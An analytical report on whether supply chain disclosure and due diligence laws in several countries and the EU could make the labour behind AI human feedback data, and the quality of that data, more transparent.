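# Supply chain disclosure law as a model for transparency about human feedback labour

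## Human feedback work and what a disclosure law would ask

Human feedback is the judgements, corrections and example answers that people supply to train or test an AI model. Developers, the companies that build the models, buy most of it from vendors, the outsourcing firms and online platforms that recruit and manage human feedback workers. These workers may be employees, contractors or crowd workers (freelancers who pick up tasks through a platform). Outsiders know little about them. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a study for SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies, reports that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used.

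One possible remedy is a disclosure law, which makes a company publish what it does about a problem without requiring it to solve the problem. Several countries already have such laws for forced labour. Large companies covered by these laws publish a yearly modern slavery statement, which describes what they do about slavery in their own business and among their suppliers. These laws are the closest precedent with a track record, and the question is whether a similar law would work for human feedback labour.

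A disclosure law could be said to work if it improved workers' pay, hours and security, or if it made outsiders better able to judge the data. Human feedback is oversight data when developers use it to steer a model's behaviour or to check whether the model behaves as intended. Anyone deciding how far to trust that data would want to know who supplied it, under what instructions and in how much time.

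Poor working conditions and unreliable feedback often occur in the same workplace. A woman who rated answers for Google's Gemini chatbot told the Guardian's Varsha Bansal that her employer had cut the time for each task from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words, sometimes more, and she began to doubt the quality of her own ratings. The sociologist Casilli (2025) reprinted Bansal's report in full in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. But one problem can also occur without the other. A lawyer on a high hourly rate may write excellent training material under a contract that can end tomorrow, and a badly paid labeller may be accurate. A law that addresses only one problem could therefore do little about the other.

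### How human feedback trains a model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether two common painkillers are safe to take together, and the chatbot drafts two answers. A worker reads both, picks the one that better fits the developer's guidelines, and marks any violations. One rater Bansal interviewed described her job in almost these terms.

A single choice carries little information, so the developer uses many thousands of them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a score. In the usual formulation, if the two answers get scores a and b, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the choices that workers made. The developer then has the chatbot generate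 new answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the chatbot to favour answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Developers use a reward model to reduce cost. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, explains that the model stands in for people, so the developer needs their judgement less often.

It also means that workers' habits affect users indirectly. If hurried raters tend to pick the longer or more confident answer, the reward model learns to score length and confidence highly, and the chatbot learns to give longer, more confident answers.

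Comparisons are only one form of human feedback. Before collecting any, developers usually train the model on demonstrations, which are good answers to sample questions, often written by people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes the standard sequence as demonstrations, then a reward model, then optimisation against that model, and adds that in practice developers keep returning to the earlier stages with new data. According to the statistical overview *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), comparison took on such a large role because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

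The early operations were small. For InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a paper on whose values such training encodes, recounts that OpenAI initially told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. An instruction like that shapes every comparison made under it, and someone who saw only the finished dataset could not easily infer it.

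Workers also rate and flag answers for safety, which can mean long exposure to violent or sexual text. Developers do not always use these ratings in training. Google told the Guardian that its raters' scores help measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Even on that account, the ratings are oversight data, and poor ratings leave Google with a worse idea of how its products behave.

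The newest form is the written grading standard, or rubric. Models improved quickly at programming partly because a computer can test code by running it. No comparable test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers pay professionals to list what a good piece of work contains, and graders mark the model's attempts against the list. A rubric for a memo on a lease might award points for stating the notice period and deduct them for citing a nonexistent case.

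AI systems now supply some of this feedback. A model can compare two answers far faster and more cheaply than a person can, though *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the trained model may inherit the biases of the model that judges it. Some raters at GlobalLogic, the vendor behind much of Google's rating work, believe that their judgements are training their replacement, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. People are still in demand, however. Mercor, a San Francisco vendor of training data, was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day in August 2026, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is roughly $130 a day each. Automation seems to have moved human effort towards tasks that models cannot yet judge reliably, so a disclosure duty that covered only people who compare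 answers would miss a growing part of the work.

### From developer to worker

At Google, several companies can stand between a model and the person rating it. Google contracts with GlobalLogic, which belongs to the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi. GlobalLogic started in 2023 with 25 "super raters", workers told Bansal, and built the team up to almost 2,000. It brought in staffing firms to recruit at that pace. The raters' letter to executives of both companies, published as the Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter*, describes several such firms supplying people for the same work. A rater may spend the day improving a Google product under GlobalLogic's managers while a third company pays the wages. Subcontracted super raters earned about $10 an hour less than GlobalLogic's direct hires, according to one worker's account in Business Standard.

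When GlobalLogic laid off raters in 2025, a Google spokesperson said the raters were employees of GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, not of Alphabet, Google's parent company. This may well describe the contracts accurately. It also explains why supply chain law appeals to campaigners, since a disclosure law can bind the company buying the work, which labour law mostly doesn't do because it applies mainly to the employer.

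Other chains cross several borders. Humans in the Loop, a Bulgarian social enterprise that labels data for AI companies, contracts workers directly in Bulgaria and passes further work to charities and small firms, mainly in Western Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. In *Fairwork AI Ratings 2024/5*, Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues (2025) found that when their fieldwork began in 2024, the company could not show sufficiently reliable monitoring of whether subcontracted workers got the conditions it had set. The company promotes itself as a provider of ethical work for refugees, and it cooperated with the researchers. A large developer with a dozen vendors and less interest in working conditions probably knows less about how its subcontracted workers are treated.

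The size of the whole market is hard to measure. Alyanak and colleagues identified 116 outsourcing firms that do data work, excluding crowd platforms, and 94% of them appeared to place some or all of the work in the Global South. Silva used public sources to count at least 30 intermediaries serving Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, 18 of them for Amazon alone. The true number is likely higher because the companies do not publish lists of their intermediaries.

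A market for specialists has grown up alongside this older outsourcing trade. The journalist Billy Perrigo revealed in 2023 that Kenyan workers on an OpenAI project earned less than $2 an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that in October 2026 recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour to train models. That is an advertised rate rather than a record of actual pay, and advertised rates vary enormously. In early December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* showed rates for US-based roles in law, medicine and finance from $24 an hour at one platform to $300 at another.

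High pay does not make this work secure. Katya, a former journalist who had lost her marketing work to AI, answered an advertisement from the recruiter Crossing Hurdles, which passed her to Mercor. There she joined several hundred people writing sample questions, ideal answers and rubrics. Managers referred to the developer only as "the client". The project stopped two days after she began, and days later a supervisor announced that it was over. The Verge and New York Magazine told her story under a pseudonym, and 凤凰网 published a Chinese version, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026).

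The two markets also overlap. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists the platform Outlier among the brokers of highly credentialed professionals. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes an Outlier worker in India whose task was to compare pairs of answers. A vendor's name alone would not show which kind of work a developer had bought, and an average wage across both markets would reveal little about either.

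### Two kinds of law

A due diligence law requires a company to look for harms in its supply chain and act on what it finds. *Fragmented Responsibility* (2026), a report by the Aapti Institute for the German development agency GIZ, describes the usual duties: map the risks, adopt preventive policies, give workers a way to complain, provide a remedy, and report publicly. For a buyer of human feedback, Thomson Reuters would add checks on the buyer's own rates, deadlines and payment terms, because these can cause the harm.

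If a developer's vendor pays less than the local minimum wage, the developer could comply with a pure disclosure law by stating, accurately, that it has no process for checking vendors' pay. A due diligence law would require it to check and to act on what it finds. In practice the two categories overlap, since due diligence laws normally include a duty to report.

Due diligence is the stronger duty, but experts whom Aapti interviewed preferred enforced disclosure of labour conditions, modelled on reporting rules for mining and oil. They argued that a company can satisfy a due diligence duty by following and documenting a procedure without improving anything, whereas published facts about labour could make outsourcing costly for companies that do it badly. Silva wants developers both to disclose labour conditions and to carry out due diligence.

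Much depends on which facts a disclosure law requires. Facts useful to workers include the names of vendors and subcontractors, pay for all hours worked, and notice periods. For the data, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives an early list. It recommends that developers describe how they select and train evaluators, how they choose examples, what type of feedback they collect, and how they check quality and consistency. The two lists share little beyond recruitment and training, although time per task would belong on both.

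### From a published statement to a better outcome

Disclosure works only if five things happen. The developer has to find out what happens in its supply chain and report it truthfully, somebody has to read the report and react, the developer has to change how it buys, and the change has to benefit the worker or the data. If each step happened four times in five, independently of the rest, all five would happen about one time in three. The steps are not really independent, though, because a developer that expects attentive readers has more reason to investigate and to be honest.

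Labour conditions are difficult to find out about partly because workers cannot speak freely. One data labeller could not name a former employer to the news agency AFP because of a non-disclosure agreement. Such agreements are common in the industry, according to the AFP article, which appears in *New Report by AFP* (Casilli, 2025). Developers can still choose to inspect vendors. Amazon screens the labelling vendors in its cloud marketplace for cybersecurity and for whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements, but Silva found no indication that it screens for labour conditions. Information about the data should be easier to get, because the work runs through software that can log the time and result of each task.

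Truthful reporting takes more than avoiding false statements. When SOMO asked about its findings, Amazon pointed to supply chain standards that it says apply to all suppliers, but this answer doesn't show what workers earn. Quality figures can also mislead. A common one is the agreement rate, the share of items to which two workers, judging separately, give the same label. At GlobalLogic, raters who disagreed held meetings to settle the difference, and one of them told Bansal that the more domineering person bullied the other into changing the answer. An agreement rate calculated after such meetings would look excellent even if the raters had often disagreed at first.

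The labour and data halves of a disclosure report would need different readers. Fairwork (2025), the research project behind the Humans in the Loop assessment, publishes scores on the theory that comparable ratings inform clients, investors and workers clearly and so create "reputational and market incentives" for firms to improve. This requires readers who care about labour and have some influence over the company. The data half can be useful without any public outcry, because an auditor who learns that unqualified people rated a model's medical answers can discount the developer's safety claims. Casper, Davies and colleagues suggest private disclosure to auditors where publication would be risky.

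Developers can change conditions through their buying. Silva reports that a single client can account for 14% to 48% of a vendor's revenue. But the easiest change for a developer is to end the contract. Google ended its contract with the vendor Appen in 2024, a year after US workers on the project won a pay rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google cited efficiency, and the timing does not prove that the rise was the cause. Ahmad (2026) notes in *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy* that more than 1,000 Kenyan data workers lost their jobs when Meta ended its contract with the labelling firm Sama. No disclosure law prompted either decision, but both show that a developer could respond to an embarrassing report in a way that leaves the workers it covers worse off.

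If the developer stays and pays more, the money reaches workers only if each intermediary passes it on. For the data to improve, better pay or longer timers must also lead to better judgements. The GlobalLogic raters say in their letter that they do ("When employees suffer, products suffer"), but they were bargaining at the time, and settling the question requires experiments.

Disclosure might also help workers more directly. Katya never learned whose model she was training. If the developer had been required to name its vendors and projects, she or a union could have taken a complaint to the developer without waiting for investors to read the disclosure.

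## What existing supply chain laws require and whether they reach human feedback work

The main supply chain laws do not mention human feedback, but they could still apply to it. They would cover Katya, the former journalist whose project stopped two days after she joined, only if her case met several conditions. The developer would have to be large enough and in the right line of business. Her treatment would have to be a kind of harm that the law covers. And because she was a freelancer who reached the project through a recruiter and a vendor, she would have to count as part of the developer's supply chain.

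### Laws that require a statement

California passed its Transparency in Supply Chains Act in 2010. The UK, Australia and Canada followed in 2015, 2018 and 2023.

| Law | Who must report | On what | Where the report appears | Penalty on paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Retailers and manufacturers doing business in the state, with worldwide receipts above US$100 million | Efforts against slavery and trafficking in the direct supply chain for tangible goods | Company website, with a link on the homepage | Court order at the Attorney General's request |
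| UK | Companies that supply goods or services, do some business in the UK and have a turnover of £36 million or more | Steps against slavery and trafficking in the business and its supply chains, if any | Company website, with a link on the homepage | Court order, then an unlimited fine for defying it |
| Australia | Entities based or operating in Australia with consolidated revenue of at least A$100 million | Modern slavery risks in operations and supply chains, and the response to them | Free public register | The minister may name the company |
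| Canada | Producers and importers of goods that have a Canadian stock listing, or a Canadian link and two of: C$20 million in assets, C$40 million in revenue, 250 employees | Steps to reduce the risk of forced and child labour in making those goods | Company website and a public register | Fine of up to C$250,000 |

The Californian law, which FindLaw reproduces as it stood in January 2026, requires a company to disclose "to what extent, if any" it checks its product supply chains for slavery and trafficking, audits suppliers, has direct suppliers certify that their materials comply with local slavery laws, holds its own staff and contractors to internal standards, and trains the managers in charge of supply. The company must also disclose if no outside party did the checks, or if the audits were not independent and unannounced. Because of the words "if any", a company that does none of these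 things can comply by saying so.

Section 54 of the UK's *Modern Slavery Act 2015* makes the same option explicit. A company must publish either the steps it took during the year or a statement that it took no such steps. The second kind is perfectly lawful as long as the board approves it and a director signs it. For companies that have something to report, the Act suggests six topics:

- the company's structure, business and supply chains;
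- its policies on slavery and trafficking;
- its due diligence processes;
- the parts of the business and supply chains at risk, and how the company assesses and manages that risk;
- its effectiveness, measured against indicators of its own choosing;
- the training available to staff.

The explanatory notes to the *Modern Slavery Act 2015* confirm that none of the six is compulsory. If a company publishes nothing, the government can seek an injunction, and a company that ignores it could face an unlimited fine, according to *The United Kingdom Modern Slavery Act*, a summary by the UN's drugs and crime office (UNODC). Under the UK guidance that UNODC quotes, consumers, investors and campaign groups are responsible for putting pressure on a company that has done too little.

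Australia turned a similar list into requirements. Section 16 of its Act, in the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Modern Slavery Act 2018* (2024), sets out the mandatory criteria. A statement must:

- identify the reporting company;
- describe its structure, operations and supply chains;
- describe the risks of modern slavery in the operations and supply chains of the company and any entities it owns or controls;
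- describe what the company and those entities did to assess and address the risks, including due diligence and remediation;
- describe how the company assesses whether those actions work;
- describe how it consulted the entities it owns or controls;
- include anything else the company considers relevant.

Leaving the risks out of a statement therefore breaks the law in Australia but not in Britain. The consequences in Australia are mild. The minister can request an explanation or a correction, allowing at least 28 days, and can publish the company's name if it does not respond. A company asked only for an explanation can apparently avoid being named by sending one, however thin. Australia also has an Anti-Slavery Commissioner, but the Act bars the Commissioner from investigating individual cases.

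In July 2026 the Australian government announced plans for civil penalties for breaches of the reporting rules and a new criminal offence of failing to prevent modern slavery. *Strengthening Australia’s legislative response to modern slavery in supply chains* (Attorney-General's Department, 2026) sets out how the offence might work. A corporation with revenue above A$100 million could be guilty if modern slavery occurred in its supply chain, even without its knowledge, unless it could show that it had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. One option for the maximum fine is three times what the corporation gained or, if that can't be determined, 10% of its annual turnover. The proposals were open for consultation until 25 September 2026 and did not yet have final government approval.

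Canada's *Fighting Against Forced Labour and Child Labour in Supply Chains Act* (Department of Justice Canada, 2023) already makes it an offence to fail to report or to knowingly make a misleading statement, with a fine of up to C$250,000. Directors who authorised or acquiesced in an offence are also liable. Officials can enter premises and copy computer records to check compliance. The required contents of a report resemble those in Britain and Australia. Unusually, a company must also report anything it did to make up for income that the most vulnerable families lost because of its own efforts to remove forced or child labour. A similar question would be well worth asking a developer that drops a vendor after bad publicity.

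None of the four laws requires a company to name its suppliers, or to say what the suppliers' workers earn or how much notice they get. A complete and honest statement could leave out every fact Katya would have needed to take a complaint to the developer. It could also leave out everything an auditor would want to know about the data, because the laws do not cover the quality of what a supplier delivers.

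### Laws that require action

France's duty of vigilance law of 2017 applies to companies with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, counting subsidiaries. They must publish a vigilance plan and carry it out. The plan has to map risks to human rights, health, safety and the environment, and explain how the company reduces those risks, receives complaints, monitors results, and checks its subsidiaries, subcontractors and established suppliers. If a company ignores a formal notice for three months, unions, campaign groups and others with a legal interest can ask a court to order compliance. People harmed because a company neglected its duties can sue for damages.

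Norway's Transparency Act, in force since July 2022, requires larger companies to carry out due diligence on human rights and decent working conditions and to publish an account of it every year. It also gives anyone the right to ask a covered company in writing how it deals with actual or potential harm, either in general or for a particular product or service. The company normally has three weeks to reply in writing, or two months if the request is especially burdensome. It may refuse if the request is too vague or clearly unreasonable, or if it concerns personal data or commercially sensitive matters. Those exceptions do not let it withhold what it knows about actual harm to fundamental human rights.

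A union could use this right to ask a covered developer how it guards against unpaid work among the people who rate a particular chatbot. The developer might refuse to name the vendor, arguing that this would help competitors. It might also reply, truthfully, that it had examined other suppliers first and had not reached this one. But the union would have chosen the subject, whereas the company chooses what to cover in an annual statement. A developer that also sells hardware can write at length there about mines and factories without mentioning raters.

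Germany's Supply Chain Due Diligence Act covers companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany. They must analyse risks in their supply chains, prevent and remedy violations, and run a complaints procedure. The Act also requires an annual report, but KPMG Law's *Supply Chain Act* describes a draft, approved by the cabinet in September 2025, that would remove this duty. The government's bill in the federal parliament would keep the other duties but limit fines to serious breaches. According to the legal publisher R&W (2025), companies could still be fined for failings such as having no preventive measures, no remedies or no adequate complaints procedure.

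The change began in practice before any vote. Taylor Wessing's *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change* (2026) reports that the economics ministry told the regulator in September 2025 to pursue only serious violations. The regulator switched off its online reporting form that November. The Bundestag debated the bill in January 2026. CorA-Netzwerk's *Keine Abschwächung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes (LkSG)* (2026), an entry in the parliamentary lobby register, shows that the coalition of campaign groups was still lobbying against the bill at the end of June.

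Germany is moving towards the opposite of a disclosure law, in which companies must look for harm and act on it but no longer have to report on this each year. KPMG Law expects dropping the report to have little practical effect. That may be true for workers, if companies keep up their remaining duties. But the report was the most useful part of the law for outsiders trying to judge oversight data.

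The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive is due to replace the German Act and set a common standard. EUR-Lex publishes the consolidated text as *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). As adopted in 2024, the directive covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million. Amendments of February 2026, also on EUR-Lex, raised the thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. Non-EU companies are covered if their turnover within the EU exceeds €1.5 billion, whatever their headcount. According to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* (2026), companies will have to comply from July 2029 and publish annual statements for financial years starting in 2030 or later. Countries must cap fines at 3% of worldwide turnover. The amendments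 deleted the EU-wide rule on liability, so whether victims can sue now depends on national law. They also allow countries to cut back existing due diligence laws to match the directive, so the scope of the French law may shrink as well.

The amendments also changed how a company looks for harm. It first carries out a scoping exercise, using only reasonably available information, to find the areas where harm is most likely and most severe, and then investigates those areas in depth. A developer that makes devices would have decades of reporting on mines and electronics factories to draw on in the scoping exercise, but vendors' non-disclosure agreements hide much of the human feedback trade. The trade could therefore escape closer investigation.

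A developer that does investigate may request information from a business partner with fewer than 5,000 employees only when it cannot reasonably get the information another way. Requests about pay should usually meet this condition, because vendors seldom publish what they pay.

The directive goes further than any of the disclosure laws by setting rules for suspending a business relationship. If a company cannot stop a harm by other means, it may have to suspend the relationship, but it must first consider whether suspension would do clearly more damage than the harm. If it goes ahead, it must give reasonable notice and take steps to limit the effects. If such a rule had applied when Meta left the labelling firm Sama, and Meta had left because of harm to workers, it would have had to consider the more than 1,000 people who lost their jobs. The rule covers only suspensions in response to harm,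 so it probably would not apply to a developer that ends a contract for efficiency, the reason Google gave for dropping Appen.

### Which developers fall within the laws

California's law does not cover most AI companies. According to the California Attorney General's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, it applies to a company only if the company identifies itself as a retailer or manufacturer on its state tax return. A developer whose main business is software does not, whatever its revenue. Amazon may well count as a retailer, but it would only have to report on the direct supply chain for the tangible goods it sells, not on the people who label data for its cloud services.

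Canada's law has a similar limit, because its reporting duty on companies concerns goods. Public Safety Canada's *Guidance for Government institutions*, though written for public bodies, defines goods as tangible property and expressly excludes software services. A developer that imports servers or sells its own phones might have to report, but only on forced labour in making that equipment. Only tangible property qualifies as assets in Canada, according to Dickinson Wright's *Public Safety Canada Releases Updated Guidance on Forced and Child Labour*, so intellectual property there would not count towards a developer's link to the country. Companies that only sell or distribute goods are not expected to report, as McCarthy Tétrault's *Important Updates to Public Safety Canada Guidance* explains.

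Headcount thresholds cause a different problem, because an AI developer can earn a great deal with few staff. The EU directive would not cover a European developer with a turnover of €10 billion and 4,000 employees, since an EU company must exceed both the turnover and headcount thresholds. It would cover an American rival of the same size if the rival earned more than €1.5 billion of its turnover in the EU. The German Act would cover neither company unless it had 1,000 employees in Germany, and the French law would cover neither because 4,000 employees is below both of its headcount thresholds.

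Laws that accept any two of three size measures are better at covering rich developers with few employees. Norway's Transparency Act, as passed in 2021, counts a company as large if it exceeds two of the following: 70 million kroner in revenue, 35 million kroner in assets and 50 full-time staff. Such developers would qualify on revenue and assets. But a foreign company must also be liable to tax in Norway for the Act to cover it, and a developer that sells subscriptions to Norwegians from abroad may not be.

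Vendors can also look small because their contractors may not count as employees. Canada's test counts full-time, part-time and temporary employees anywhere in the world but not independent contractors, according to Blakes' *Public Safety Canada Updates Guidance on Forced and Child Labour Legislation*. The 30,000 contractors Mercor was paying in August 2026 would therefore not count towards the 250-employee threshold. The EU directive is somewhat stricter and includes people in non-standard jobs if they meet the EU courts' criteria for being a worker, which many freelancers would first have to prove.

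The UK and Australian laws are the disclosure laws most likely to cover a large developer. Both include services, measure a company's size by revenue alone, and count the revenue of subsidiaries. Both also apply to foreign companies that do business in the country, so a developer with sales offices in London and Sydney could easily owe a statement in each country. However, one of these laws has the weakest demands of the disclosure laws, and the other has the weakest penalty.

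### What counts as forced labour

Developers that have to report must cover modern slavery, which is a much narrower category than poor working conditions. A 1930 convention of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, defines forced labour as work that someone exacts from a person "under the menace of any penalty" and that the person did not offer to do voluntarily. Canada's Act adopts this definition and adds work that people do in circumstances that could reasonably make them fear for their own safety or that of someone they know. The UK and Australian Acts refer instead to criminal offences, including slavery, servitude, forced labour and trafficking. The Australian Act also covers debt bondage, deceptive recruiting and the worst forms of child labour.

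The ILO lists eleven indicators to help inspectors recognise forced labour: abuse of vulnerability, deception, restriction of movement, isolation, physical and sexual violence, intimidation and threats, retention of identity documents, withholding of wages, debt bondage, abusive working and living conditions, and excessive overtime. Sometimes a single indicator is enough to suggest forced labour, but in other cases it takes several together.

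Some human feedback work could meet this standard. A vendor would raise obvious concerns if it kept a refugee's passport or made recruits pay off a training debt before leaving. But human feedback workers commonly make other kinds of complaints.

Low pay is the most familiar problem. The Kenyan workers on the OpenAI project who earned less than $2 an hour were badly paid by almost any standard, but the ILO does not treat low wages alone as forced labour. It also does not count a worker's need for money as a penalty, unless an employer exploits that need to impose conditions the worker would otherwise refuse.

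Unpaid waiting seems closer to the ILO's indicators of forced labour, which include withholding of wages. That indicator refers to an employer who deliberately holds back earnings so that the worker cannot afford to leave. A crowd worker who spends an unpaid hour refreshing a page for tasks loses an hour's income but can still log off. The case would look different if the platform withheld money already earned until the worker completed more tasks.

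Distressing content might qualify as abusive working conditions, an indicator of forced labour. If a vendor promised translation work and then assigned descriptions of child abuse, deception would be a second indicator. But the work is harmful rather than forced if the person knew what it involved and can resign without penalty. The assessment would therefore depend on what the vendor had told recruits and what happened to those who tried to stop.

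Forced labour laws fit the sudden loss of an account worst of all, because they protect people who cannot leave, and a worker whose account disappears overnight wanted to stay. This was Katya's complaint. A threat to close an account could matter more, since the ILO reads "penalty" broadly enough to include the loss of rights or privileges. If managers used that threat to make people work through the night, it might count as intimidation. Still, no developer would have to mention an abruptly cancelled project in a modern slavery statement. The proposed Australian offence would not change this, because it would cover slavery, servitude, forced labour and debt bondage, and would leave out even deceptive recruiting.

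The due diligence laws cover more of these complaints. Norway's definition of decent working conditions includes health and safety at work and a living wage. The German Act prohibits withholding an adequate wage, which means at least the local legal minimum, and covers workplace safety failures. The annex to the EU directive goes further by protecting a living wage for employees, safe and healthy conditions, reasonable hours and "an adequate living income for self-employed workers". A platform could breach the living income standard without forcing anyone to work if it paid freelancers only for completed tasks, and so little that a full week of working and waiting for tasks left them in poverty.

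Even these broader laws would do little to help people judge the data. A 15-minute deadline for checking a long answer might be reported as a cause of stress, but none of the laws covers whether it also made the ratings unreliable, or what qualifications and instructions the raters had.

### Whether a freelancer belongs to the supply chain

Australian guidance largely rules out the argument that a supply chain consists only of companies, and that someone who picks up tasks on a website is neither a developer's supplier nor part of its operations. The Attorney-General's Department points out that the Act does not define "supply chains", but the official guidance describes them as the products and services, "including labour", that contribute to what a company provides. The description extends beyond direct suppliers. Sample questions and rubrics from Katya would contribute to a model, so they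 would be part of the developer's supply chain despite the two intermediaries between her and the developer.

A vendor's crowd workers could count as part of either its operations or its supply chain. In Australia the classification has little effect, because a company's statement must describe the risks in both. Appen, a vendor headquartered in Sydney, could not leave out its freelancers on the ground that they are not employees. The UK Act also refers to a company's supply chains and to "any part of its own business", but it does not define these phrases. Nor does it require a company to describe its supply chains or business, so a company could leave freelancers out of its British statement without deciding how to classify them.

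Under the EU directive, a company's "chain of activities" includes the work of its upstream business partners in developing a product or service. This fits human feedback well, since the platform or outsourcing firm would be the business partner. That firm's freelancers are not its employees, but the amended directive also recognises as stakeholders any individuals whose rights a business partner's operations could directly affect. The wording is least clear for freelancers whom a developer hires directly, as OpenAI hired some InstructGPT contractors through Upwork. They are not employees and may not be the kind of "entity" that the directive calls a business partner. The sensible reading is that they work within the developer's own operations, especially since the annex protects self-employed workers by name, but no court has ruled on this yet.

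French law covers subcontractors and suppliers with which the company has an established commercial relationship. A vendor that a developer has bought from for years clearly qualifies, but a recruiter that supplied people for a single short project may not.

Employment status matters far more in labour law than in supply chain law. The EU's separate directive on platform work, also on EUR-Lex, addresses the consequences for people whom platforms wrongly treat as self-employed. A worker who successfully challenges that classification may gain a minimum wage or paid leave from the platform. A buyer's duties under supply chain law do not depend on the worker's status, which is an advantage, but the law requires too little detail. A developer can accept that freelancers belong to its supply chain, list them under "professional services" and never mention that they trained its model, because neither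 the UK topics nor the Australian criteria require it to separate human feedback from legal advice or office cleaning.

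## What economic and legal theory predicts about mandatory disclosure

If a law required developers to report on human feedback separately from their other purchases, its effect would depend on how developers responded. Theorists disagree about how they would respond.

The usual case for disclosure laws is that companies will improve their conduct because they expect customers, investors or campaigners to reward or punish them for what they disclose. *The Transparency Trap* (Hess, 2019) uses the example of American food labels, which let shoppers compare sugar and calories and so give producers a reason to make healthier food. Companies may also learn from reporting, because the staff who collect the information find out what their employer is doing. Hess notes that these laws also appeal to legislators because they cost the government little and attract support across the political spectrum.

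An older economic argument suggests that a law may be unnecessary. If every developer knows how its vendors treat workers and can prove it at no cost, the developer with the best vendors will publish its proof. Readers will then assume that the silent developers are worse than average, so the next best has a reason to publish too, and this continues until only the worst stays silent. *Optimal Disclosure Mandate in Supply Chains* (Wong, Yang and Zhukov, 2024) traces the argument to two papers from 1981. The argument fails if readers cannot tell whether a silent company is hiding something or simply doesn't know. Disclosure was also incomplete in the laboratory games in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), where players disclosed favourable information but withheld less favourable information.

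A duty to publish would help in these cases if the developer already had the information. But finding out what a subcontracted rater earns takes money and effort, and a developer can choose not to find out.

### When a buyer prefers not to know

*Managing Supplier Social & Environmental Impacts with Voluntary vs. Mandatory Disclosure* (Kalkanci and Plambeck, 2016) models the manager of a company that buys from a supplier, and the investors who value that company. The supplier may be causing harm, such as unsafe working conditions, that could cost the buyer money later. To maximise the company's market value, the manager decides whether to pay to learn about the harm, how much to spend on reducing it, and whether to tell investors. Investors know that the manager may hide bad news. They value the company based on the future costs they expect from the harm and what the company spends on learning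 about it and reducing it.

Kalkanci and Plambeck then add a duty to disclose whatever the manager learns, and find that it deters the manager from learning. Because a buyer must know about harm to reduce it, expected harm rises under conditions they consider plausible. The duty can reduce expected harm only if buyers face moderately high future costs from it.

Investors tend to assume the worst about a company that reports nothing, according to Calvert (2020), in *The Costs and Benefits of Supply Chain Transparency*, an article for Stanford's business school. If disclosure is voluntary, a manager can investigate, publish good news to remove the suspicion, and keep quiet about bad news. If disclosure is compulsory, silence from a law-abiding company means only that it has found nothing to report. Investors then have less reason to be suspicious, so a manager has less to gain from investigating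 and risks having to publish something damaging. Calvert explains that the model also covers a company that publicly promises, before it investigates, to disclose whatever it finds.

An example with invented numbers, not taken from Kalkanci and Plambeck, shows how the incentive can reverse. Investigating a vendor costs a developer 1. The vendor has a 30% chance of having a problem, such as unpaid training hours, and fixing it early would be worth 5 to the developer.

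| Rule | Expected benefit of investigating | Cost of investigating | Penalty for not investigating | Does the developer investigate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to publish | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | 1 | None | Yes, it gains 0.5 |
| Duty to publish findings, at a reputational cost of 3 | 0.3 × (5 − 3) = 0.6 | 1 | None | No, it would lose 0.4 |
| Same duty, with a penalty | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes, it loses 0.4 instead of 0.5 |

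In the second case, the problem stays unrepaired because the law made it expensive to discover. Any reputational cost above about 1.7 would have deterred the developer. The penalty only has to exceed 0.4, so it can be well below the cost of investigating.

Imposing a larger fine for the harm would also work. If the risk of that fine made early repair worth 7, the expected benefit would be 1.2 even with publication, and the developer would investigate without any penalty for failing to look. This is closer to what Kalkanci and Plambeck recommend. Kalkanci told Calvert that compulsory disclosure needs "an adequate prospect of penalties for suppliers' impacts". A due diligence law instead penalises the failure to look. Australia's proposed offence combines the two approaches by making companies liable for the harm but giving them a defence if they took reasonable steps.

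The example assumes that nobody blames a developer for its ignorance. If customers judged a developer as harshly for admitting it had not checked as for reporting an embarrassing finding, it would have a reason to investigate even without the threat of a fine. The effect of a disclosure law therefore depends heavily on whether anyone reacts when a company states, as British law allows, that it took no steps.

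Kalkanci and Plambeck also find that the disclosure duty always raises the buyer's expected profit and market value, even when it increases harm. A developer could therefore have good reason to welcome a disclosure law that did not help its vendors' workers. Hess cites LeBaron and Rühmkorf, who argue that companies lobbied for Britain's Modern Slavery Act to avoid stricter rules.

In the model, when a buyer has several possible suppliers, the duty favours staying with one and learning about it over searching for a less harmful one. This result is more encouraging for workers who fear losing a contract. But when several buyers share a supplier, as developers often share vendors, the duty can lead the buyers to cooperate and still increase the harm the supplier does.

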